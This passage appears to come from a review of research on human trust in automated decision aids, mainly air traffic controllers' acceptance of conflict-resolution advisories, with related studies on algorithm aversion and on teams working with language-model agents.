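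Controllers may not be able to describe their own habits accurately. To help them do so, Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues had 13 Swedish controllers solve a conflict in a simulator, then showed each one a video of where they had been looking (*Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*). Two aircraft were converging at right angles at the same height. Two others, one crossing 1,000 feet above them and one 1,000 feet below, obstructed the simple solution of a climb or descent. Even with only four aircraft in the sector, the controllers differed widely in the information they used, when they acted and how they resolved the conflict.

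Records of real traffic suggest that controllers strongly prefer changing an aircraft's height to turning it. Renkhoff (2025), in *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace*, used 13 weeks of Swedish data to estimate where aircraft would have gone without the controller's instructions. By this estimate, 3,720 changes of height and 135 turns resolved a potential conflict. Renkhoff had to guess the controllers' intentions, and counted any predicted approach within 10 nautical miles and 1,200 feet as a potential conflict, though the usual limits are 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet. Even so, the difference is so large that the recommendations of an aid limited to turns would often differ from these controllers' choices, whether or not the controllers were satisficing.

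### A missing goal or missing information

The controllers whom D'Arcy and Della Rocco interviewed said that they consider how a pilot's request will affect the controllers in the next sectors. Many programs could leave this out. In the earlier example, the aid's turn in front of aircraft B adds 2 miles to A's flight, and the controller's turn behind B adds 5. Suppose that the aid's route also brings A close to a third aircraft in the next sector, and that the controller there has to add another 6 miles to separate them. The aid's route then adds 8 miles in total, compared with 5 for the first controller's route. An aid that measured the extra distance over both sectors would also choose the turn behind B.

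The measure should include a person's goal only if the work is meant to serve that goal. Suppose the controller prefers to turn A behind B because she can then hand over the sector sooner and take her break. The airline and its passengers gain nothing from the extra 3 miles, so the absence of her goal from the measure is not evidence for her choice.

Experts and optimising programs can each have information that the other lacks, as two fires described by Klein and colleagues show. In the first, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire was in the basement. A program working from the building's floor plan would have had no record of the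 heat or the quiet.

In the second, a commander found flames in the laundry chute of an apartment building. He had seen no smoke from outside, so he thought the fire was just starting and sent crews to the lower floors to stop it, but it had already spread above them. With a heat sensor upstairs, he would have known to start evacuating the building.

When only one side has the relevant information, its choice is more likely to be right. A controller may have just heard from a pilot about turbulence, while her aid may have data on an aircraft that has not yet reached her screen. Neither is always better informed, even about where the aircraft are. Renkhoff found that the computer predictions stored in the Swedish data often did not match an aircraft's actual position, even at about the time of the prediction. Sharing the information should remove this kind of disagreement if the person can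 explain what she knows, which the firefighter in the hot, quiet house could not do.

### Planning at the edge of the rule

An optimiser often produces a plan that only just satisfies a rule. If every mile between two aircraft requires extra flying, a program that minimises extra flying will bring them as close together as the rule allows. Leaving a margin has no benefit in the calculation if the program treats its forecast as exact.

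Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule requires 5 nautical miles and that the forecast error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mile. The actual distance will then be within 1 mile of the plan about 68% of the time. If σ is the standard deviation and d the planned distance, the chance that the aircraft come closer than 5 miles is

Φ((5 − d) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A plan for 5.1 miles fails if the actual distance is more than 0.1 miles below the forecast, which happens about 46% of the time. The controller's plan for 8 miles fails only if the forecast is more than 3 miles too high, or about 0.1% of the time.

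The aid and the controller chose different spacings because the model had no limit on the chance of aircraft getting too close. An engineer can add one by changing the rule from "plan for at least 5 miles" to "keep the chance of less than 5 miles at or below 0.1%". The required distance is then 5 + 3.09σ. When σ is 1 mile, the aid plans for about 8.1 miles, almost exactly what the controller chose without calculating a probability.

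The table gives the chance of failure for other forecast errors, including for the aid's original route, which left 5.5 miles.

| Standard deviation of the error (miles) | Plan for 5.1 miles | Plan for 5.5 miles | Plan for 8 miles | Distance needed for a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 40% | 6.7% | 11.2 miles |
| 1 | 46% | 31% | 0.1% | 8.1 miles |
| 0.5 | 42% | 16% | almost zero | 6.5 miles |
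| 0.25 | 34% | 2.3% | almost zero | 5.8 miles |

The program that ignores forecast error is wrong in every row, but the controller is sometimes wrong too. If the forecasts are accurate to a quarter of a mile, her 8 miles is over 2 miles more than she needs. If they are accurate only to 2 miles, she is taking a risk of about 1 in 15. Many of the controllers D'Arcy and Della Rocco interviewed said they leave more room in bad weather. That makes sense if bad weather makes aircraft harder to predict, but the interviews don't show whether controllers leave the right amount.

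### The work of carrying out a plan

A plan that fails need not bring aircraft dangerously close, because the controller can see it going wrong and turn an aircraft again. Meyer and colleagues count monitoring as a separate step in resolving a conflict, after detecting it, considering solutions and carrying one out. The controller keeps checking the predicted distance between the aircraft until they have passed their closest point. A route with half a mile to spare needs more of this attention than one with 3 miles to spare, but an aid that minimises extra distance flown does not account for the difference.

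We can work out how much this matters in the example. Take the forecast error as 1 mile again, and let c be the cost of rescuing a failed plan, measured in miles of flying. It should cover both the second turn and the controller's time. The expected costs of the two routes are:

- in front of B: 2 + 0.309c
- behind B: 5 + 0.001c

They are equal when c is about 10 miles. If a rescue costs more than that, the controller made the better choice, and if it costs less, the aid did. (This leaves out the 0.1% limit on risk, which would rule out the route in front of B whatever a rescue cost.)

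On a quiet night, a second turn may add little work because the controller has time to watch both aircraft. In a crowded sector, it may distract her from another conflict, and c could be very large. An aid that accounted for c would recommend wider spacing as she got busier. Many controllers say they widen spacing when they are busy, and that they become more cautious when they are tired.

It is hard to put a number on c, because someone has to decide how much fuel a minute of a controller's attention is worth. But leaving c out treats her attention as worth nothing. The same problem affects plans that save a little distance by using more instructions. In a hypothetical case, a plan with four small speed changes might save a mile over one with a single turn, but the controller has to make four radio calls and check that each instruction has worked.

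### When several answers are good

Suppose an engineer has made all these corrections and the aid finds two plans with the same risk and workload. Turning A behind B adds 5.00 miles of flying, and turning B behind A adds 5.02. The aid recommends turning A because an optimiser ranks options by any difference, however small. But if each estimate of extra flying has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 miles, the plan that looks shorter has only about a 52% chance of being shorter. A controller who turns B because her instructor always did is therefore almost as likely to choose the shorter plan. A slight change in the wind forecast could also reverse the aid's recommendation.

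Controllers' disagreements with each other suggest that many conflicts are like this. Westin had controllers solve the same conflict four times without telling them it was the same. Each controller was fairly consistent about the broad plan, such as whether to send an aircraft in front or behind, but not about whether to turn it left or right, or by how many degrees. The controllers also disagreed with each other about how to solve the conflict. *Air traffic controller decision-making consistency and consensus in conflict solution performance* reports two simulations of this kind. The researchers identified four clusters of consistent behaviour, and every participant fitted at least one. Preferences also vary by place. Westin recounts that in tests of an earlier decision aid, controllers in Lisbon tended to prefer turns, while those in Malmö tended to prefer changes of height.

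If four plans are equally good and each controller picks one at random, two controllers will choose the same plan a quarter of the time. If an aid also recommends one of the four, its recommendation will differ from a controller's choice 75% of the time, although nobody has made a mistake. A high rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence against either side unless we know how often competent people disagree among themselves. The choice between equally good plans may still matter if a partner has to anticipate it.

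Experts can also disagree because some of them have bad habits, so their disagreement doesn't prove that their plans are equally good. We can check this by scoring both plans on the corrected measure. If turning B added only 3 miles, at the same risk and with no more work, the aid would be right, and the controller who turned A would have stopped looking too soon, like the commander who never thought of the rope.

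Optimised solutions are more likely to differ from experts' choices when there are many combinations to consider. With ten aircraft and five possible instructions for each, there are nearly 10 million combinations, and no controller can examine more than a few. Klein accepts that recognition has limits. He found that people tend to compare options when a problem has many combinations, when the data are abstract or when they have to justify their choice. He also warns that people who rely on recognition may fail to optimise when they need to, for example when an army has to work out the worst thing its enemy could do.

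A designer can always add a goal to the measure, or increase a safety margin, until the aid's answer matches whatever the controller did, but that would not show that she was right. The forecast error in the separation example is a better reason to change the model, because an engineer can measure it by comparing past forecasts with where the aircraft went.

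## Do controllers reject safe advice that differs from their own solution?

In the main experiment on this question, air traffic controllers accepted 75% of safe advisories based on their own earlier solutions and 57% of those based on a colleague's. They were less likely to accept a solution that differed from their own, but they still accepted most of them. They rejected a quarter of their own solutions, believing that a computer had produced them.

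### The argument for a mismatch

In a 2016 article, Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn argued that controllers reject aids partly because the aids optimise while controllers satisfice. They added that a single optimised answer can hide the reasoning behind it, which makes it hard for the controller to check. They expected the problem to be worst when a tool is new, because people learn to trust a tool by using it but may refuse to use one they don't yet trust. An aid that at first solved conflicts the way the controller does might avoid this problem.

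The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) warns controllers of coming conflicts. According to a study by Bolic that Westin summarises, controllers rejected URET in conflict situations because it did not fit their way of managing conflicts. They found it too slow, since they had often spotted the conflict before the warning came. They used it instead to amend routes and to replace flight strips, the slips on which they keep each flight's details.

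URET is weak evidence for the argument. It was meant to detect conflicts, and the complaint was that its warnings came late, which is little help to a controller whether she satisfices or optimises. Westin also cites simulations in which controllers felt that an aid was "fighting" them over how to solve a conflict. These are more relevant, but satisficing is only one possible cause of such a disagreement.

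When two aircraft meet at right angles, controllers often say they would turn one behind the other, which takes less monitoring, or turn both slightly to share the extra distance. Westin notes that either plan could be mathematically optimal under some measure. Strategic conformance covers all disagreements, whatever their cause. Its definition refers to the machine's "apparent" method because a controller sees only the advice and has to guess at the reasoning.

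### Replaying controllers' own solutions

To test the idea, researchers needed advice that matched a particular controller's solution, which no existing program could guarantee. In a European project called MUFASA, they recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them as automated advice. Every advisory was safe, so false alarms and bad predictions could not explain the rejections.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Most of them handled en-route traffic, and they had 2.5 years of experience on average. The experiment took four weeks:

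1. In the first week, each controller solved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic simulations. Each simulation contained one planned conflict among other traffic. The researchers rotated and relabelled four basic scenarios to make 16, so controllers met each conflict four times without knowing it.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories. Half of each controller's advisories were her own solutions. The other half came from colleagues who had moved a different aircraft, or had used a different type or direction of manoeuvre.
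3. In the last week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they took to be an automated aid. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and if they rejected it they could solve the conflict themselves.

Each controller did the last step twice. In one version, the simulator carried out an advisory only if the controller accepted it, and in the other, it did so unless the controller vetoed it. Westin detected no difference between the two versions and combined them, which gives 512 advisories.

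| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |

Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions, according to the counts in the thesis, and 56.6% of their colleagues' solutions. The gap is 18 percentage points, so the average controller accepted 12 of her own 16 solutions and 9 of the 16 from colleagues. If whose solution it was made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 200 such experiments. The 2016 article reports 76.2% acceptance for controllers' own solutions, but it also reports a relative increase of 33%, which fits the thesis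 figure better, since 75.0/56.6 is about 1.33 and 76.2/56.6 is about 1.35.

The higher number of rejections accounts for roughly a third of the one-second gap in response time, because rejections take longer than acceptances. If controllers had rejected only 25% of their colleagues' solutions, at the speeds in the table, their average response would have taken 0.75 × 5.0 + 0.25 × 7.2, or about 5.6 seconds. Controllers were also slower to accept a colleague's solution than their own, as one would expect if an unfamiliar plan takes longer to check.

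The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully. The heavy and light scenarios also contained different conflicts, whose geometry may have contributed to the difference. But if Westin is right, an aid could have a high acceptance rate just because its users are too busy to evaluate its advice fully.

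### A different solution, but not an optimised one

Every advisory was a working controller's solution, not an optimising algorithm's, and all 16 controllers may have been satisficing when they recorded their solutions. The experiment therefore tests whether people resist solutions that differ from their own, not whether they resist optimisation. On this evidence, controllers should show the same resistance to a satisficing machine whose solutions differ from theirs, but not to an optimiser that chooses their usual turn.

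Controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, but they also rejected 25% of their own. If we take 25% as the baseline, more than half of the rejections of colleagues' solutions would have happened even if the advice had matched the controller's own solution. Both rates may have been raised by the instructions, in which the researchers told controllers that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred.

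The colleagues' solutions may also have been worse on average. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers turn aircraft A and four turn aircraft B. Then 12 of the 16 advisories are to turn A when controllers receive their own solutions, but only four are when they receive contrasting ones. If turning A is better, controllers could prefer their own solutions because those are better on average, regardless of whose they are. The researchers could have avoided this by pairing controllers and having each pair swap solutions, but they drew the contrasting solution from any colleague. Westin acknowledges that the conflicts in this experiment favoured certain solutions, for instance because one turn added less distance than another.

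The solutions recorded in the simulation may also differ from what the controllers would do at work. The simulation ran at four times normal speed and allowed only changes of heading and speed, although the Swedish traffic records discussed earlier suggest that controllers mostly change an aircraft's height. The controllers used an experimental display that coloured the headings leading to a conflict, and several felt "driven" by it when they were busy.

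### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Perhaps a controller who rejects her own earlier solution has simply changed her mind. Suppose she accepts every replay that matches what she would do now, and accepts the rest as often as she accepts a colleague's solution. If m is the share of replays that still match, then

m + (1 − m) × 0.566 = 0.75

which gives m = 0.42. For changes of mind to explain all the rejections, more than half of the replays would have to differ from what the controller now wanted. If the differences were only slight, she would presumably accept those replays more readily than a colleague's contrasting plan, so even fewer could match.

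Controllers tend to be consistent in their broad plan but vary the details. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* gives figures for 14 Swedish participants, five experienced controllers and nine trainees, who each solved one right-angle conflict four times. Seven participants turned the aircraft they had chosen to move behind the other at least three times out of four. Four turned it in front at least three times, and three did each twice. But only three participants consistently turned the same aircraft to the right.

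Eleven of the 14 were therefore consistent about passing behind or in front. But a person who tossed a coin each time would meet the three-out-of-four criterion five times in eight, so about nine of the 14 would have met it by chance. The researchers also classified the solutions in three other ways, and ten participants were consistent all four times on at least one of the four classifications. That standard is stricter, but having four ways to meet it makes it easier. Participants' own accounts of their preferences were also unreliable. Seven consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, but nobody chose that solution when the researchers asked afterwards which one they preferred.

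Inconsistency could thus explain many of the rejections if controllers care about details such as which aircraft turns and how far, but this is less likely if they care only about the broad plan. The researchers may also have replayed the wrong details. Westin was puzzled that controllers took longer to reject a colleague's solution than their own, because he had expected them to dismiss an unfamiliar plan quickly. He suspects that some of the "own" solutions they rejected did not closely match their usual style, perhaps because the controllers had improved with practice since the first session.

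Another possibility is a bias against machines. In an earlier replay experiment by Fuld and colleagues, operators blamed automation for errors more readily than they blamed themselves, although all the errors were their own. Such a bias could explain why controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. It would not explain the gap between their own and their colleagues' solutions, because they believed both came from a machine.

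Westin tested for bias with the five experienced Swedish controllers. In one run he told them that a human controller had produced the advice, and in another that automation had. They accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so the experiment had almost no chance of detecting an effect on acceptance. The one advisory they rejected was a controller's own solution, labelled as coming from automation.

In the questionnaires, the controllers on average rated the "human" solutions as more like their own, even though the solutions were the same under both labels. But two of the five gave neutral answers to every question comparing the sources, so the difference comes from only three people. Two of the five also reported accepting advisories they disagreed with. One participant explained that he or she "had no reason to distrust them". Counting accepted advisories can therefore overstate how often controllers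 agree with them, especially in a simulation where the researchers have promised that the advice is safe.

Controllers may also reject advice because they don't understand it. The nine trainees tried two versions of the display, one showing which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed and a fuller one showing this for all speeds at once. They found the reasoning behind a solution easier to see with the fuller version, but accepted the same number of advisories with each. The difference may have been too slight to matter, because both versions showed where the other aircraft restricted movement but neither explained why the aid had chosen one safe heading over another.

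The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own solutions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's (66.7%). This difference of two advisories is far from statistically significant, though Westin and colleagues describe it as a replication of the main result. With the experienced controllers included, participants in the two follow-ups accepted 23 of 28 advisories based on their own solutions and 22 of 28 based on a colleague's.

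The gap may have nearly disappeared in the follow-ups because the samples were small, or because the researchers used each participant's typical solution, whereas the first experiment relied partly on exact replays. The researchers also chose a right-angle conflict so that no solution would be obviously better. If controllers in the first experiment preferred their own solutions partly because those solutions were better, the gap should shrink when no solution has an advantage. The follow-ups are consistent with this explanation but too small to confirm it.

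### Adding a computed optimum

A later European project, MAHALO, did include an optimising program. Westin, Borst and colleagues ran the experiment with 34 controllers and analysed results from 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). They had far more experience than the group in Ireland, averaging 21 and 17 years.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, she supervised a simulated agent that handled routine traffic and advised her on conflicts. The experiment used two conflicts, one with the aircraft converging at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees. For each conflict, she received three kinds of advice:

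- personal advice, based on how she had solved that conflict before;
- group advice, from a program trained on the controllers' combined solutions;
- optimised advice, from a program that learned to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible, without using any controller's solutions.

The researchers showed each kind of advice at three levels of transparency. The simplest display showed only a line for the recommended heading. The second added the diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third added a written explanation that included the program's target spacing. Each controller completed 18 short runs, one for each combination of two conflicts, three kinds of advice and three displays.

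Controllers could now carry out the advice as given, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude, so acceptance was no longer a yes-or-no measure. Only the Swedish controllers could reject an advisory outright and move the other aircraft. The acceptance results are therefore not comparable with those from Ireland, but the agreement ratings and the changes to the spacing show the controllers' responses in more detail.

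| Simulation | Spacing the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings | Average change controllers made to the advised spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised advice higher than personal and group | Personal 1.6, group 1.5, optimised 0.5 miles |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 | Personal and optimised advice higher than group | Personal 0.7, group 1.5, optimised 2.0 miles |
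| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 | Personal and group advice higher than optimised | Significantly larger for optimised than for the others |

Controllers do not seem to have objected to optimisation as such, since optimised advice came last only for the 134-degree conflict in Sweden. For the 68-degree conflict in Italy, controllers agreed with the optimised advice more than with the personal advice and generally accepted it without changes. They even rated it as more similar to how they would have solved the conflict themselves.

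That last result casts doubt on how well the personal advice matched each controller. The researchers had planned to train a separate program on each controller's solutions but had too little data, so they worked out each controller's habits from six attempts at each conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much space they left. The "personal" advice may therefore not have matched what controllers wanted, which would make personal advice look less useful than it could be.

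The optimised advice also differed between the two countries, because the researchers had given the program different options for how far ahead to look and how much space to leave. In Italy it appeared 20 seconds into the run and aimed for fairly tight spacing. In Sweden it appeared after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most of the personal advice, and aimed for about twice the usual minimum of 5 miles. The Swedish controllers therefore complained that the spacing was too wide, whereas we might expect complaints that it was too tight if a program plans at the edge of the rule. For the 134-degree conflict, with the fullest display, they typically reduced the spacing. How controllers respond to "optimised advice" depends on which optimum the engineers set the program to find.

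Westin and colleagues think spacing explains much of the pattern. They divided the controllers in each simulation into two equal groups according to how close their usual spacing was to the optimised plan's. The closer group tended to respond more favourably. In Italy, for example, when the 134-degree conflict was shown on the fullest display, the typical controller in the closer group left the optimised spacing unchanged, while the typical one in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles.

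The idea is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven measures, three displays and four simulations gave 84 possible comparisons between the groups, of which about four would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. Eleven did, but in one of those the group farther from the optimised spacing agreed with the advice more. Each group had only seven or nine people. Unsurprisingly, controllers who prefer a different spacing from the optimised one make larger changes to it.

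Transparency had no significant overall effect, and where it seemed to matter, it often made responses less favourable. In their guidelines based on the project, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude that transparency is not required as long as the system is "doing the right thing". They see the greatest benefit in personalised advice with little explanation. However, the lack of an overall effect in a sample of 32 is weak evidence that explanations are unnecessary. The results for the 68-degree conflict in Italy also fit poorly with their guideline that controllers are more likely to accept and agree with personalised advice.

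Cocchioni and colleagues offer a more convincing account, suggesting that explanations sometimes reduced acceptance because they helped controllers notice that they disagreed with the advice. A controller who sees only a recommended heading may accept it without realising how much space it will leave between aircraft. If the display also shows that the program's target is 10.5 miles, and she thinks 7 is enough, she has a reason to change the heading. Whether her change is an improvement depends on how much space the aircraft need, which the experiment's ratings did not measure.

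## Does disagreement make people trust a machine less?

Disagreement modestly lowers people's trust in a machine when they have no other way to judge it, but the effect seems to disappear once they learn how often the machine is right. A controller who rejects a machine's advisory rarely finds out whether it would have worked better than her own plan. But she can see how often the machine's advice matches her plan, and she may treat that as a sign of its quality.

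### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person is right with probability p, a machine is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate machine on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 58%, so agreement helps her tell them apart. If she is guessing, she will agree with either machine half the time and learn nothing from it. It therefore makes sense for her to pay most attention to agreement on questions she feels sure about, as long as she is usually right when she feels sure.

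Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people trust a machine less when it disagrees with them. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. For each case, they read 22 facts about the pair, gave an answer, saw a model's answer and then gave a final one, without being told which answers were right.

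In the first 20 cases, an earlier group of workers had felt confident and had mostly given the same answer, which was wrong in six of them. The researchers wrote the model's answers themselves, in three versions with equal accuracy:

| Version | Cases where the model gave the popular answer | Cases where it gave the other answer | Model right in those cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
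| High agreement | 20 | 0 | – | 70% |
| Medium agreement | 14 | 6 | 3 | 70% |
| Low agreement | 8 | 12 | 6 | 70% |

A participant who assumed she was always right when confident would have estimated the accuracy of these models at 100%, 70% and 40%. Participants rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable, and said they trusted it more, when it agreed with them more often.

Participants then judged ten cases that people tend to find difficult, on which all three models gave identical answers. When their first answer differed from the model's, participants who had seen the high-agreement model switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the low-agreement model, by 0.49 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, a random participant from the high-agreement group would switch more often than one from the low-agreement group about 64% of the time.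 Participants who had seen more agreement also followed the model more often when it was wrong.

They relied most on the high-agreement version of the model, from which they had the least to learn. It repeated all six of the common mistakes, while the low-agreement version got those six right but made six different mistakes.

Another of Lu and Yin's experiments varied how confident people were when they disagreed with the model. If they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing with it when they felt sure reduced their later reliance by about 0.28 standard deviations, compared with disagreeing when they felt unsure. If they had felt unsure about the cases where they agreed, how sure they felt when they disagreed made no detectable difference. An experienced controller is probably closer to the first situation, because she feels sure of most of her decisions.

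This result is less secure than the first. It comes from 308 of the 402 participants. The groups differed in how much they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin removed the people who had agreed with it most. Removing people because of what they did during an experiment can undo the benefit of assigning them to groups at random.

In another experiment, 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. Those given the higher figure relied on the model more, by 0.39 standard deviations on one measure and 0.32 on the other. How often the model had agreed with them no longer had a significant overall effect.

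People can also use the accuracy figure to judge their own accuracy. Suppose a participant disagreed with the model on 10 of the 20 cases and then learns that it got 16 right. The model was wrong only four times, so she was right in at most four of the disagreements and at most 14 cases overall. Her disagreement with the model then gives her a good reason to trust it more.

### Visible mistakes

People may also lose trust because they have seen the machine fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this with statistical models that forecast better than people did. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played university admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done relative to their classmates. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, some saw the results of the model's forecasts, some saw both and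 some saw neither. Each then chose whether to be paid according to the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

Participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 2.49 among those who had seen only its results and 3.04 among those who had seen no results. Those who saw only the model's results made no practice forecasts, so they could not have noticed disagreements with their own answers, and seeing the model's errors was enough to lower their confidence.

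The choice was also costly, since participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice results saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that compared them.

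Some of the loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In a study about ranking the 50 American states by airline passengers, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 ranks exactly right. It got six. Those who had seen its results expected about 15. But participants also overestimated their own accuracy, and the model's average error was about half of theirs. People who learn that a machine is less accurate than they thought should still use it if they are even less accurate themselves.

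Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, studied what happens when people see both disagreement and the right answer. In each of 40 trials, 75 participants chose which of two pictures they had seen earlier, saw an aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

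Trust fell more after the aid's failures than it rose after its successes. A success raised trust more if the participant's first choice had been wrong. Because there were only two pictures, this means the aid had disagreed with her and been right. A failure lowered trust slightly more if her first choice had been right, though this difference was only marginally significant. Disagreement can therefore raise trust as well as lower it when people get feedback. A controller who never sees how the aid's plan would have turned out cannot gain trust in this way.

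### Advice that people cannot explain

It is not clear that people distrust a machine because they can't follow its reasoning, or that they would trust a clearer one more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) found that people who could see the workings of a simple model were better at anticipating its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

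This is consistent with the mixed results for transparency among Italian and Swedish controllers, where explanations may have helped people notice disagreements. If explanations do have this effect, a study that finds lower trust after an explanation may be measuring the effect of disagreement.

### Why people sometimes prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give more weight to advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. This seems to contradict the conclusion of Dietvorst and colleagues.

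The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the participants had different experience of the algorithm. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make a series of mistakes. In all four of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies that included a group who had seen no forecasts, that group was also more confident, on average, in the model than in the human forecaster. In the larger airline study, for example, their average confidence was 3.75 in the model and 2.92 in themselves. People seem to start with a favourable view of algorithms and revise it sharply when they see errors.

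It also matters whom the algorithm would replace. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people chose the model more often when the alternative was another participant than when it was themselves. This comparison is between separate studies, but it suggests that people who prefer an algorithm to other people's advice may not prefer it to their own judgement, which is what a controller compares the aid with.

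The kind of question may matter too. In their review of earlier work, Logg and colleagues describe people relying more on friends than on recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes, which are matters of taste. Finally, Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one set of forecasts and keep it unchanged. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) argue in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people may be readier to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts.

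### Seeing the machine's answer first

People can also trust a machine too much. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change a flight's route in response to problems such as thunderstorms. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning aid:

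- In the first, the pilot sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time.
- In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the third, the computer also suggested a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem.

Each pilot worked on four cases. In the third, the computer produced a poor route because it treated the weather forecast as certain, much like the aid in the earlier example that planned for 5.1 miles of spacing. The researchers wanted to know whether pilots who were shown a suggestion automatically would be less likely to use what they knew about forecasts to reject it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports on the same experiment that one design led four times as many pilots to accept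 a poor change of route.

With only ten pilots per version, a fourfold difference can depend on a few people. If four out of ten pilots accept a plan in one group and one out of ten in the other, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The experiment is better evidence that experienced pilots can accept a bad plan than of how much the design increased the risk.

The pilots' behaviour in the first case, which involved a line of storms, suggests why the order matters. One pilot with the sketching version looked at the radar and decided he would have to go north or south. While sketching a southern route, he reasoned that the storm might move further south than forecast, so he left more room. A pilot with the automatic version started from the computer's northern route and compared its estimated figures with those of the original plan. Someone who starts that way may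 never ask whether the forecast behind the figures is reliable.

A satisficer is especially susceptible to this effect because, if a program shows her its plan before she has thought of her own, she considers that plan first and may stop there if it looks acceptable. Satisficing could then lead her to accept an optimiser's advice too readily, which is the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts.

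Whether a pilot sees the computer's route before or after planning her own also affects whether she notices a disagreement. Lu and Yin's participants gave their own answer before they saw the model's, so any difference was obvious. A pilot who sees the computer's route first may have no plan of her own to compare it with.

### Disagreeing with language models

The studies from 2015 and 2021 used statistical models or simulated advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to language models, using two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one type of question, the human team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and then chose what to submit.

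Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams did better than either the people or the agents alone. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities, and replaced a correct answer of their own with a wrong AI answer in 1.7%. These experts were slightly too stubborn on balance, but they rarely made either mistake. When an agent's explanation cited specific clues in the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer, so some explanations seem to help.

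Agreement strongly influenced teams here too. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the share of cases in which teams missed a correct AI suggestion rose to 64.5%. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which may partly explain it, but a team whose answer matches that of one of two agents has two votes out of three, and keeping that answer is often sensible. The 64.5% covers only cases in which the team was wrong, so to show a bias we would also need to know how often such shared answers were right.

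On another type of question, the agents could answer for the team unless the team muted them. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it, which fits Lu and Yin's finding that people rely on accuracy when they can see it. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and answered 30% to 80% of the questions correctly. When people and agents disagreed, choosing by the agents' confidence scores was hardly better than chance. Players would have more reason to give way to an agent that was usually right when it disagreed with them.

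### When it is reasonable to lose trust
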